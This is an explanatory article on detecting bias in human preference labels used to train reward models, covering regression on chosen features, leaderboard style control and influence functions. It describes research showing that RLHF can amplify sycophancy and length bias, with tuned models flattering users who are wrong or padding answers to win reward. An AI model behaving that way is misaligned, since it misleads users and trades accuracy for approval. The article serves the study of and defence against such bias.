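# Training classifiers to detect bias in human feedback data

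## What preference labels are and what it means to detect bias in them

Companies that build chat assistants tune their language models on human judgements. A person reads a prompt with two candidate responses and picks the one they think is better, and training then shifts the model towards the kind of response that people pick. Developers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The judgements can be biased, because people may pick a response for being longer, agreeing with them or using more bold type, whether or not it is the better answer. Researchers have therefore built detectors, which are trained models or fitted statistics that flag biased patterns in the data, biased judgements or biased judges.

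### How people produce the labels

A preference label records which of two responses to a prompt a person picked. The prompt and its two responses are a preference pair, and the person is an annotator. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes two main sources of labels. Developers buy some from data vendors, whose paid workers follow long written instructions and deliver labels in weekly batches. Others come from users, when a chat product shows them two responses side by side and asks which is better. Public comparison sites ("arenas") collect votes in the same way. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,293 French-language votes from one arena, the government-backed Compar:IA, where visitors compare two models and learn the models' names only after voting.

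Annotators are often asked how strongly they prefer one response over the other. A five-point scale runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", while an eight-point scale has no tie, so annotators have to pick a side. Training usually discards the strength of the preference and keeps only the choice of A or B. This label doesn't include the annotator's reason. It is also relative, since, as Lambert points out, the chosen response only has to be better than the alternative on the screen, and both may be wrong.

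### How a reward model learns from them

Nobody can ask a human about every response that a model produces during tuning, so developers train a stand-in. A reward model is typically a language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number, a score for a response to a given prompt. The link between scores and labels is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It makes the chance that A beats B the logistic function of the difference in their scores:

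P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labels in the dataset as probable as possible under this formula, which pushes the score of each chosen response above that of the rejected one. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt would not change any prediction.

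Equivalently, the log-odds that A beats B are r(A) − r(B), where log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of winning to the chance of losing.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) explains that using the formula on human labels assumes every response has a fixed true value and annotators depart from it only at random. This assumption does not allow for a bias that many annotators share.

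### Adding a term for bias

To give it a place, split the log-odds into two parts:

log-odds(A beats B) = q(A) − q(B) + b × (f(A) − f(B))

In this version, q is the quality of a response by the standard the labels are meant to measure, f is a countable feature such as length, and b is the strength of the bias. If b is zero, the labels depend only on quality and chance.

Suppose two responses are equally good, one is 300 words long and the other 100, and b is 0.2 per hundred words. The quality difference is 0 and the length difference is 2, so the log-odds in favour of the longer response are 0.4, and annotators would choose it about 60% of the time. If the shorter response were better by 0.4 on the same scale, the quality and length terms would cancel. Annotators would then split evenly, and the labels would no longer show any advantage for the better response.

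A reward model trained on the first of those splits learns to score the longer response 0.4 higher. It has access only to the sum of the two terms, not to each one separately. More labels of the same kind do not help. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) explains that many different reward functions fit the same preference data however large it grows, so a feature that has no bearing on quality can be impossible to tell from one that does.

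Zilinskas and colleagues fitted an equation of this form to the Compar:IA votes. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with 8.3% higher odds of winning, and the same increase in bold type with 11.0% higher odds. For two otherwise equal responses, that means splits of roughly 52 to 48 and 53 to 47, much smaller effects than in the example above. Because nobody had measured the quality of each answer, their equation replaces q with the overall strength of the model that wrote the response. A long answer that won because it was more complete therefore adds to the length coefficient just as a padded one does. The estimates also depend on which other features are in the equation. The figure for bold type was 27.0% with no other features, 19.0% with four other formatting features, and 11.0% once length and measures of language were added.

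### Why a small lean matters

Tuning favours responses that the reward model scores highly, so it also optimises for any bias the reward model has learnt. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined this effect in the smaller models of the time, using preference datasets that favoured longer answers only slightly. Yet on WebGPT, a set of human-labelled answers to open questions, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length, tuning increased the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens (word pieces), and only 2% of the gain in reward came from anything other than length. On a set of technical questions that share was 53%, so the severity varies a lot with the data. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains the general mechanism for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. If labels favour agreement on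 average, measured in log-odds, then under idealised conditions the learned reward also favours it, and even weak optimisation against that reward increases agreement. In the paper's tests of public reward models on prompts that contained a user's mistake, agreeing answers received a higher average reward than correcting ones on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. Penalising one known bias during tuning is not enough. When Lamparth and colleagues added a length penalty, the responses got shorter, but the model became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions.

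### Bias, noise and taste

Annotators also make plain mistakes. They misread, get tired or click the wrong button. Where such errors follow no consistent direction they are label noise, and the difference from bias shows up as labels accumulate. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, put the distinction clearly: effects that are independent between annotators and centred on the true preference average out, while a persistent shift in one direction survives the averaging. (Their own candidate for such a shift, annotators whose judgement changes under distressing work, is a hypothesis that they have not yet tested.)

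When two responses are equally good, chance moves the split by about 5 percentage points either way among 100 annotators and by about half a point among 10,000. A true 60/40 lean is therefore barely distinguishable from chance with 100 annotators but clear with 10,000. If one label in ten flips at random, a pair that should split 80/20 splits 74/26. The better response still gets most of the labels, but the reward model learns a smaller difference than it should.

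Annotators who contradict themselves can add bias to a dataset as well as random noise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes one who scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, which looks random. In a second dataset, people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The more inconsistent half of annotators gave ratings 13 points lower on average than the other half, so they were more permissive. These were ratings of single items rather than choices between two responses, but with either kind of label, a detector that treats every self-contradiction as random error can miss a systematic bias.

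Taste is harder to set apart. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual judgements behind two datasets in which several people had labelled each pair. Annotators diverged on about 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. In the samples of these disagreements that the researchers read by hand, errors in the responses played a part in only 14% and 24% of cases, respectively. Verbosity played a part in 38% and 44%, where one person wanted the detail and another did not, and neither was mistaken about what they wanted.

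This makes bias hard to detect. In the 60/40 example, the labels would be exactly the same whether every annotator slightly favors long answers in a way they would reject on reflection, or 60 of the 100 have good use for the extra detail and 40 do not.

Whether a pattern in the labels is bias depends on a stated standard, a description of what the labels are supposed to measure. If the standard is "the more accurate and complete answer, with no credit for words that add nothing", a 60/40 split between two equally accurate and complete answers is bias. If it is "the answer that users of this product would rather read", the same split may be a correct measurement. An instruction to pick the more "helpful" response is too vague to be a standard. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one annotator may take the word to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable, and each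 can apply their own reading so consistently that no consistency check would catch it.

Even for length, the feature that researchers have studied most, it is debatable what counts as bias. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a paper about removing length from reward scores, notes that the right correlation between length and preference may not be zero, since thorough answers tend to run longer and some users ask for them. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their model rankings, before and after removing the effect of formatting, with seven benchmarks that measure capability without human votes. The adjusted ranking agreed slightly less well with all seven, though none of the differences was statistically clear. This is weak evidence against calling a feature a bias just because it predicts votes, and it does not show that voters are right to favor formatting.

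### Three questions for a detector

People trying to detect bias in preference data may be asking any of three questions, and a method for answering one may be useless for the others.

*Is the dataset biased overall?* The answer is a number, such as an estimate of b with a margin of error, and it doesn't show whether any particular label is biased. A developer might use it to decide whether to correct the reward model or rewrite the annotators' instructions.

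A developer who wants to delete or flip bad labels needs to know which labels are wrong because of the bias, and this is much harder to determine. In the worked example, 60 of 100 annotators chose the longer response, when about 50 would have done so without the bias. About ten labels are therefore due to length, but all 60 annotators saw the same pair of texts, so a detector can't tell from the texts which ten. Biased labels are easier to detect individually when one response is clearly better and the annotator chose the other.

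Detecting bias can mean identifying which annotators are biased, based on each person's whole record of labels. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) simulate two annotators who see identical scores for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity but weight them differently, and they treat the one with the wrong weights as biased. With real data, this is often difficult because nobody recorded who gave which label. The Compar:IA release has no user identifiers, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk observe that datasets open to analysis do not reliably include them.

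The answers for a dataset and for its individual annotators can be opposite. If all annotators favour long answers to the same degree, the dataset is biased but no individual stands out from the rest. If half of them favour long answers and half favour short ones, every annotator is biased but the estimate of b for the dataset is near zero.

### How to tell whether a detector works

Most detectors that assess individual labels give each one a suspicion score, and the user flags every label that scores above some threshold. The true positive rate is the share of biased labels flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of unbiased labels flagged. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

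Researchers often summarize a detector's performance across all thresholds with the AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly drawn biased label gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly drawn unbiased one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

Computing any of these requires knowing which labels are biased, so researchers usually plant the bias themselves. Min and colleagues, for instance, took 15,000 preference pairs and flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour the longer response. In a separate experiment, they flipped 4.17% to favour the more sycophantic one. These percentages are the prevalence, the share of all labels that are biased, which largely determines how useful a detector is in practice. Developers mainly notice precision, the share of flagged labels that are actually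 biased. Suppose a detector catches 80% of biased labels and wrongly flags 20% of the others. On 15,000 labels, its results would be as follows.

| Prevalence | Biased labels | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.56% | 984 | 787 | 2,803 | 22% |
| 4.17% | 626 | 501 | 2,875 | 15% |
| 1% | 150 | 120 | 2,970 | 4% |

The detector is equally good in every row and would have the same AUC, because only the prevalence of the bias changes. At 1% prevalence, a developer who deleted every flagged label would discard about 25 unbiased labels for each biased one. A stricter threshold usually improves precision but misses more of the bias.

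When nobody has deliberately altered a dataset's labels, there is no record of which ones are wrong, so someone has to reread the flagged pairs. Min and colleagues did this on an unaltered public dataset, using a detector aimed at length bias. Human reviewers judged 47 of the detector's 100 most suspect labels to be wrong, compared with 13 in a random hundred. They judged another 38 of the suspect labels to be right and 15 to be ties, so flipping all 100 would have corrected 47 labels and made 38 correct ones wrong. The reviewers checked whether each label was wrong, not whether length had caused the error.

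## Predicting labels from features chosen in advance

The simplest detectors work on a whole dataset at once. A researcher lists features that annotators might favour, measures each one in every preference pair, and fits a formula that predicts the labels from the measurements. If annotators choose the more flattering response more often than its other features would predict, flattery gets a positive weight. That weight is an estimate of b, the strength of the bias. The method needs only the responses and the labels, not a trusted set.

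### The sycophancy study

In the Anthropic paper *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked whether human labels were one reason chat assistants tell users what they want to hear. They randomly sampled 15,000 preference pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose between two replies in a conversation.

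The researchers got their features by having Claude 2 brainstorm ways responses can differ. They merged overlapping ideas and wrote 24 questions, such as which response is friendlier, more concise, more truthful or better supported by references. GPT-4 answered each question for each pair of responses with A, B or "about the same", which was scored as +1, −1 or 0. Two of the questions were about agreement with the user's views, one for stated views and one for implied views. The answers to these two questions overlapped too much to give reliable separate weights, so the researchers report a single combined effect for agreement, which leaves 23 features.

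A logistic regression then predicted the label from the scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … )))

Each φ is the pair's score on one feature, and each α is the coefficient that the regression estimates for that feature. The regression has no separate term for quality, so features such as "truthful" and "relevant" have to stand in for it.

The regression was Bayesian, so it started with an assumption about the coefficients (a prior) and revised it using the labels. The prior held that each coefficient was probably close to zero and as likely to be negative as positive. This reduces the risk of mistaking chance for a pattern, but it also hides small effects. For a feature on which half of the 15,000 pairs differ, a prior this narrow pulls the coefficient towards zero by roughly 0.05 if the features are independent, so a real effect of that size would nearly vanish from the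 results.

On 1,000 held-out test pairs, the regression predicted 71.3% of the labels correctly. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data predicted about 72%. The margin of error for a sample this size is nearly 3 points either way, so the difference could easily be due to chance. GPT-4's scores on about two dozen questions therefore predicted the labels about as well as a large model trained on the full text.

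No single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user was among the strongest features, so a response that agreed would beat an otherwise equal one that didn't at most about 56% of the time. Truthfulness also had a positive coefficient. When the researchers re-estimated the coefficients six times, leaving out a different sixth of the data each time, agreement remained among the strongest features, though an authoritative tone sometimes ranked above it.

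Agreeing with a user is a fault only when the user is wrong, and the regression had no feature for whether the user was wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) revisits the question on HH-RLHF and two other datasets, using a grader that considers whether the user's claim is valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often came where agreement was appropriate. Part of the coefficient that Sharma and colleagues found may therefore come from annotators correctly rewarding agreement with users who were right.

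### Reading a coefficient

A coefficient is the amount a feature adds to the log-odds of winning. An even choice has log-odds of 0, so a coefficient of 0.25 raises the probability of winning from 50% to 1 / (1 + exp(−0.25)), or about 56%. The strongest effects in the sycophancy study are about this size.

The same coefficient has less effect when one response is already strongly favored. If a response would win 80% of the time without the feature, a coefficient of 0.25 raises that to 84%. Coefficients also add up, so a response with four advantages of 0.25 has log-odds of 1 and wins 73% of the time. This is how features that each shift the win rate by a few points can together predict 71% of labels.

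Readers need to know a feature's unit to interpret its coefficient. In a regression on word counts, the unit might be one word, a hundred words or one standard deviation, and the coefficient changes with it. Sharma and colleagues scored a response +1 for agreeing more with the user, regardless of how much more, so their coefficients average over small and large differences.

### When a correlated feature is missing

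Suppose annotators like friendly responses and don't care about flattery, so the true coefficients are 0.5 for friendliness and 0 for flattery. But flattering responses are usually friendly too. In 1,000 pairs where one response flatters more than the other, the results might be as follows.

| The more flattering response is | Pairs | Times it wins | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| also friendlier | 800 | 498 | 62% |
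| less friendly | 200 | 76 | 38% |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 574 | 57% |

A researcher who measures only flattery sees just the bottom row, where the flattering response wins 57% of the time. The regression gives flattery a coefficient of about 0.3, larger than any coefficient in the sycophancy study. Adding friendliness to the regression separates the first two rows. The friendlier response wins 62% of the time whether or not it flatters, so the coefficient on flattery falls to 0.

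A missing feature can also hide a bias. Suppose that annotators favour flattery, with a coefficient of 0.3, and accuracy, with a coefficient of 0.5. If the flattering response is less accurate in 80% of pairs, annotators will choose it almost exactly half the time. A regression without a measure of accuracy would then give a flattery coefficient near zero.

Sharma and colleagues checked for distortion from omitted features by dropping features from the regression and re-estimating the remaining coefficients. Those coefficients changed, but agreement remained one of the strongest predictors. The check shows how much omitting features like those they measured could distort the result, but it can't rule out distortion from an unmeasured feature more closely tied to agreement than any of them.

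GPT-4 may also distort the scores. If it tends to rate the response it prefers overall as "friendlier" and "more informative" too, every score partly reflects that overall preference. The researchers checked scores by hand and got similar results with Claude 2 as the judge, so gross errors are unlikely, but the comparison with Claude 2 would not reveal a bias that both models share.

### Style control on public leaderboards

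Chatbot Arena, a public comparison site now called Arena, uses the same kind of regression to rank models. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the research group that ran the site added four style features to the usual ranking formula, under the name "style control":

log-odds(A beats B) = β(A) − β(B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Each model has a strength β, and the four z terms are the differences between the two answers in length, lists, headers and bold type. LMSYS divides each difference by the sum of the two values and then rescales it, so the same difference counts more when the values are small. Before rescaling, a 20-token difference becomes 0.33 (20/60) for answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but 0.02 (20/1,020) for answers of 500 and 520.

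The regression is meant to remove style from the ranking, but its γ coefficients also measure what voters favour. LMSYS published these coefficients for three versions of it.

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length has by far the largest effect. Increasing it by one unit on the rescaled measure raises an answer's chance of being preferred from 50% to 56%, while the same increase in lists raises it to less than 51%. The second row is a real example of a missing feature. Without length in the regression, the coefficient on lists is more than three times as large, because answers with lists tend to be long and the regression attributes some of length's effect to lists.

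After the adjustment, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMSYS points out that the analysis is observational, so the length coefficient may partly reflect real quality, as with the Compar:IA votes. It gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better.

The latest published extension, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025), added the number of emojis and the tone of the answer, which a Gemini model sorted into five categories from "very negative" to "very positive". Length still had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.238. The coefficient was 0.029 for a very positive tone and −0.026 for a neutral one, while emojis made almost no difference (−0.004).

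In a raw count of votes, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. That figure doesn't isolate the effect of tone, because the count doesn't control for length or for which model wrote the answer. Surprisingly, very negative answers beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time, which Chen and colleagues attribute to users who ask the chatbot to insult them. A regression with one coefficient per tone averages those conversations with all the others.

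Features can also come from outside the text. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, from September 2025, describes another leaderboard that adjusts for length, formatting and loading time, since users may mark down an answer that is slow to appear.

### How detectors measure the features

A simple program can count some features, but others require a model to read the text. *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues, 2024) relied almost entirely on counting. It used simple rules to label new preference pairs cheaply, a technique called weak supervision, but the rules also measure how closely existing labels follow surface features. The table lists these measures alongside those from the sycophancy study and the leaderboards.

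| Feature | Measured by counting or fixed rules | Measured by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Tokens, words or characters | "Which is more concise and focused?" (Sharma and colleagues) |
| Formatting | Number of headers, lists and bold passages (LMSYS) | "Which is more structured?" (Sharma and colleagues) |
| Readability | Flesch Reading Ease (Hauptvogel and colleagues) | "Which has a higher reading age?" (Sharma and colleagues) |
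| Hedging | Search patterns for phrases of uncertainty (Hauptvogel and colleagues) | "Which is more authoritative and assertive?" (Sharma and colleagues) |
| Agreement | – | "Which agrees better with the user's beliefs?" (Sharma and colleagues) |
| Tone | VADER, a dictionary of words with emotional scores (Hauptvogel and colleagues) | Five categories from very negative to very positive (Chen and colleagues) |

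Flesch Reading Ease is 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word). Most texts score between 0 and 100, and easier texts score higher. Hauptvogel and colleagues also counted numerals and offensive words, and measured lexical diversity, the number of different words divided by the total. For the search patterns, they had GPT-4 propose phrases that might be typical of chosen or rejected responses. They kept a pattern only if it was common and appeared at least 10% more often in one group than in the other.

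Counts are easy to compute and reproduce, but they can measure something other than their name suggests. For example, longer texts repeat more words, so lexical diversity falls as length rises. Hauptvogel and colleagues found that the chosen responses were less lexically diverse in all four datasets they examined, but those responses were also longer, which may explain most of the difference in diversity.

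The table has no counting rule for agreement because a program would have to know what the user believes and what the response implies about that belief. Searching for "You're right" is easy, but it would miss a response that builds on a user's mistake without explicitly agreeing.

### How much of the labels the features explain

Hauptvogel and colleagues turned each feature into a rule, such as "pick the longer response". A rule abstains when the two responses are too similar or the values fall outside a useful range. They then combined the rules with software that weights each one by its estimated reliability. The following figures show how often the length rule and the combined rules matched the existing labels in the data used to set them up.

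| Dataset | Who gave the labels | Length rule | All rules combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | 52.4% | 53.2% |
| MT-Bench | Mainly graduate students | 70.0% | 67.8% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 57.0% | 57.4% |
| UltraFeedback, rescored | GPT-4 | 67.4% | 66.0% |

The length rule made no prediction for 5 to 11% of pairs, so the columns don't cover exactly the same labels. On HH-RLHF, surface features barely predict the labels. When a user asked what year Nebraska joined the union, the combined rules ranked the reply "What year?" above "1867". On MT-Bench, length alone predicts 70% of the labels, but this doesn't show that graduate students are more biased than crowdworkers. MT-Bench compares six models of very different ability, including GPT-4. If the stronger models wrote longer answers, length would predict the labels even if the students ignored length.

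Counting rules predicted HH-RLHF labels with 53% accuracy, compared with 71.3% for GPT-4's scores, although Sharma and colleagues used only the helpfulness part of the dataset. Most of what can be predicted about these labels therefore seems to require reading the responses. Much of it is probably not bias, because the sycophancy study's list included "truthful", "relevant" and "logically sound", which annotators are supposed to reward. High accuracy in predicting labels is therefore not evidence that a dataset is biased, and the individual coefficients matter more.

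Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, tested what hand-chosen features add to a model that already reads the text. They trained ten language models to tell chosen from rejected responses in HH-RLHF. The AUC here measures how well a model's scores separate chosen from rejected responses, not biased from unbiased labels. It ranged from 0.58 to 0.74. They then gave each model four more inputs: length, a refusal indicator, a toxicity score and the similarity in meaning between prompt and response. All ten models improved, and the best model's AUC rose from 0.74 to 0.84. When each input was added alone to that model, the AUC rose to 0.76 with refusal, 0.77 with length, 0.79 with similarity and 0.80 with toxicity.

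These gains are hard to reconcile with the paper's own description of the data. Chosen responses were on average only 16 characters longer than rejected ones. Similarity to the prompt was distributed almost identically in both groups, and the refusal rate was 72 to 73% in both. A rate that high in a dataset about helpfulness and safety suggests that the indicator also flags many responses that aren't refusals. Oprea and Bâra attribute the improvement to interactions, where a feature matters only in combination with others or with certain kinds of text. This is possible, but the four separate gains add up to 0.16, while the joint gain is 0.10, so the features appear to overlap more than they reinforce one another. The result needs independent replication before anyone relies on its size.

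Even if the improvement holds up, predicting labels more accurately is different from detecting a bias. In Oprea and Bâra's model, the effect of length varies with the text of the response, so no single coefficient measures the strength of a length bias. A simple regression predicts less well but gives developers a coefficient they can act on.

### Unlisted features and unproven causes

A regression can only test the features on its list, and its accuracy is a poor guide to whether one is missing. Suppose that annotators strongly favour a feature that appears in 1% of pairs, with a coefficient of 1. In 15,000 pairs, it would appear in 150, and annotators would prefer the response with the feature in about 110 of them, compared with the 75 expected by chance. A regression that included the feature would clearly detect this bias. Leaving the feature out would lower accuracy by only about 0.2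 percentage points, far less than the margin of error on a test of 1,000 pairs. The sycophancy study used Claude 2 to brainstorm more features, but this could only add differences that the model generated. Sparse autoencoders, which learn features from data, avoid the need for such a list.

A listed feature with a large coefficient may not be what influenced the annotators, because responses that differ in that feature can also differ in other ways. Another experiment by Sharma and colleagues shows how much these other differences can matter. They wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions, and compared a convincing response that agreed with a response that corrected the user. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing response higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually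 scored the correction higher, and even for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing response higher only 45% of the time. Much of the apparent preference for agreement was therefore due to the lack of an explanation in the bare corrections.

Distinguishing between those two explanations requires an intervention. One option is to use counterfactual pairs that differ, as far as possible, only in agreement. Another is to run randomised trials of length and formatting, which LMSYS said in 2024 it hoped to do.

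## Influence functions: tracing harmful labels with a small trusted set

Influence functions give a developer a list of labels to correct, whereas a regression only estimates how biased a whole dataset is. The functions estimate how a reward model's errors on a trusted set would change if one training label had slightly more weight. A trusted set is a small group of preference pairs whose labels the developer assumes are free of the bias. The statistician Frank Hampel described influence functions in 1974, and Min and colleagues adapted them to preference labels in the length and sycophancy experiments mentioned earlier.

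### How the score works

The developer first trains a reward model on every label, including the biased ones. Training minimises a loss, which for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice. The loss is 0.36 if the model gives that choice a probability of 70%, and 1.20 if it gives it 30%.

The next step is to compute the gradient of each label's loss, a list of numbers that shows how the loss would change if each trained parameter rose slightly. Training on a label moves the parameters in a direction that lowers that label's own loss. If the same movement raises the loss on the trusted set, the label is suspect. The influence score estimates the size of this effect:

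influence of label i = − g(trusted) · H⁻¹ · g(i)

Here g(i) is the gradient for training label i, g(trusted) is the summed gradient for the trusted set, and H is the Hessian, a table of the training loss's curvature for every pair of parameters. A positive score means that giving the label more weight would raise the loss on the trusted set, so the detector uses this score as the label's suspicion score.

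The inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, accounts for the rest of the training data. The same push from one label moves a parameter much further when few other labels constrain that parameter, because the loss is then nearly flat rather than steeply curved.

Suppose a reward model has a single parameter, w, which it adds to a response's score for every hundred words, and w is 0.4 after training. In the only trusted pair, the chosen response is 100 words shorter than the rejected one. Raising w makes the model fit this pair worse, so the gradient of the loss is positive, at 0.60. In one training pair, the annotator chose a response that was 200 words longer. Raising w makes the model fit this label better, so the gradient is negative, at −0.62. If the curvature is 0.5, the label's influence is −(0.60 × −0.62) / 0.5, or about +0.7, which makes the label suspect. If the annotator had chosen the shorter response,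 the influence would have been about −1.7.

The label scores +0.7 whether the longer response won because of its length or because it was better. A model that measures only length can't separate those cases. A real reward model has many other features, and the detector is useful only to the extent that those features help it distinguish a biased choice from a correct one.

### Making the calculation affordable

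Min and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, an open language model, by training about 42 million added parameters and leaving the rest fixed. The Hessian for these parameters would have about 42 million rows and columns, far too many to invert. They used DataInf, an approximation that estimates the curvature from the gradients. It computes a simple inverse for each training label and averages those inverses, instead of averaging the curvature over all labels and then inverting the result. The calculation then needs only dot products, which multiply two gradients entry by entry and add up the results.

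One gradient takes up 160 MB, so 100,000 of them would need 15.6 TB of storage. To shrink them, the researchers shuffled the entries of each gradient, multiplied each entry by +1 or −1 at random, and summed the results into 65,536 bins. Using the same shuffle and signs for every gradient keeps the dot products approximately right, since the errors tend to cancel. The 100,000 gradients then fit into 24.4 GB.

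Compressing the gradients took 11.1 hours, compared with 28.8 hours to run DataInf without compression. Computing the influence scores took another 92 seconds, so a developer who has saved the compressed gradients can try a different trusted set quickly. Compression made almost no difference to detection. For length, the AUC was 0.800 with compression and 0.794 without it. For sycophancy, it was 0.711 with compression and 0.715 without it.

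### The planted-bias test

For the length experiment, Min and colleagues took a fifth of their 15,000 HH-RLHF pairs and labeled the longer response as preferred in each. This changed 6.56% of all labels, since the longer response was already preferred in many of those pairs.

To plant a bias toward sycophancy in the labels, the researchers had GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro rate each response's sycophancy from 1 to 5, then averaged the two ratings. They flipped labels where the chosen response scored lower than the rejected one by less than 1.5 points, which changed 4.17% of the labels.

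The researchers built both trusted sets by filtering the dataset's validation pairs, without relabelling them. The *Concise* set contains the 2,629 pairs in which annotators chose the shorter response. The *Less Sycophantic* set contains 171 pairs in which they chose the response with the lower sycophancy rating.

The table compares influence functions with four other detectors that score each label. It gives each detector's AUC and the share of unbiased labels it wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 80% of the biased ones. Random guessing would wrongly flag 80% of the unbiased labels.

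| Detector | Length: AUC | Length: wrongly flagged | Sycophancy: AUC | Sycophancy: wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.800 | 34% | 0.711 | 51% |
| Reward model's confidence in the label | 0.616 | 64% | 0.585 | 70% |
| Entropy of the reward model's prediction | 0.589 | 67% | 0.533 | 72% |
| Mahalanobis distance from the trusted set | 0.576 | 72% | 0.560 | 76% |
| Distance to nearest trusted pairs | 0.582 | 70% | 0.533 | 77% |

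The two distance measures compare the reward model's internal activations on a training pair with those on the trusted pairs. They can pick out unusual text, but pairs with flipped labels contain ordinary text, which may be why the measures do little better than guessing.

Min and colleagues also showed GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro three worked examples, then asked them to choose the more helpful and honest response in each pair. At the same false positive rate, influence functions detected 5.3% more of the length-biased labels than GPT-4o and 25.6% more than Gemini. For sycophancy, the margins were 14.8% and 11.9%. The language models had much less information than the influence functions, although giving Gemini up to 50 examples didn't improve its results. Both models date from 2024, so these results are poor evidence of how current models would compare.

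The sycophancy result also depends on how well the ratings measure sycophancy. Two of the researchers rated 100 examples by hand. Their ratings correlated at 0.62 with each other and at 0.56 with the language models' ratings, so the models' ratings matched the researchers' nearly as well as the researchers' matched each other. Because this agreement is only moderate and the researchers flipped labels where the gap in ratings was small, a human reader might not think that some of the flips favour flattery. The researchers used the same ratings to select the trusted set, so an AUC of 0.711 partly measures how well the detector recovers the two language models' ratings of sycophancy.

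### How many of the flags are right

We can estimate precision in the sycophancy experiment by assuming that the influence scores of biased and unbiased labels follow normal distributions with equal variance. The AUC of 0.711 then implies that the two averages are 0.79 standard deviations apart. A threshold that flags 10% of unbiased labels lies 1.28 standard deviations above their average and would flag about 31% of biased labels.

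The planted prevalence is 4.17%, so about 626 of the 15,000 labels are biased. The first three rows below use the normal approximation, and the last uses the rate Min and colleagues measured.

| Unbiased labels flagged | Biased labels caught | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 39 | 144 | 21% |
| 5% | 20% | 122 | 719 | 15% |
| 10% | 31% | 194 | 1,437 | 12% |
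| 51% (measured) | 80% | 501 | 7,345 | 6% |

The approximation seems sound, at least near the last row. There it predicts that catching 80% of the biased labels means wrongly flagging 52% of the others, and the measured figure was 51%.

Length bias is easier to find, partly because the AUC is higher and more labels are biased. Under the same assumptions, flagging 10% of unbiased labels would catch 46% of the biased ones, with a precision of 25%. At the measured threshold that catches 80% of the biased labels, precision falls to 14%.

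At these rates, the scores are more useful for deciding which labels a person should reread than for deleting or flipping labels automatically. With the 10% threshold for sycophancy, a reviewer would reread 1,631 labels and find 194 biased ones, compared with about 68 in a random sample of the same size.

### What the trusted set has to contain

The shorter response won in every pair of the *Concise* set. A reward model could therefore fit the set perfectly by scoring responses on brevity alone, and any label that favors a longer response will tend to look harmful, even if that response was better.

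Min and colleagues also tested the reverse case, using the 3,492 pairs in which the longer response had won as the trusted set. The AUC fell to 0.202, much worse than guessing. Reversing the ranking would give 0.798, close to the original result, so the detector seems to have responded mainly to whether the longer or shorter response had won. Combining the two trusted sets gave results between these extremes and better than chance.

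Every planted length flip favours the longer response, so a program that only counts tokens could catch all of them by flagging each label where the longer response won. It would also flag many unbiased labels, about 72% if estimated from the flipping rule or 61% if estimated from the proportion of longer winners in the validation pairs. Its AUC would therefore be between 0.64 and 0.70. This is better than the other four detectors in the comparison, and the program needs neither a reward model nor a trusted set. Influence functions still do better, at 0.800, but they beat this simple rule by less than they beat the detectors that the researchers chose.

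A trusted set can be small. In repeated trials with random subsets, the AUC stopped improving at about 50 pairs for length bias and 100 for sycophancy. An expert could label that many in a few days.

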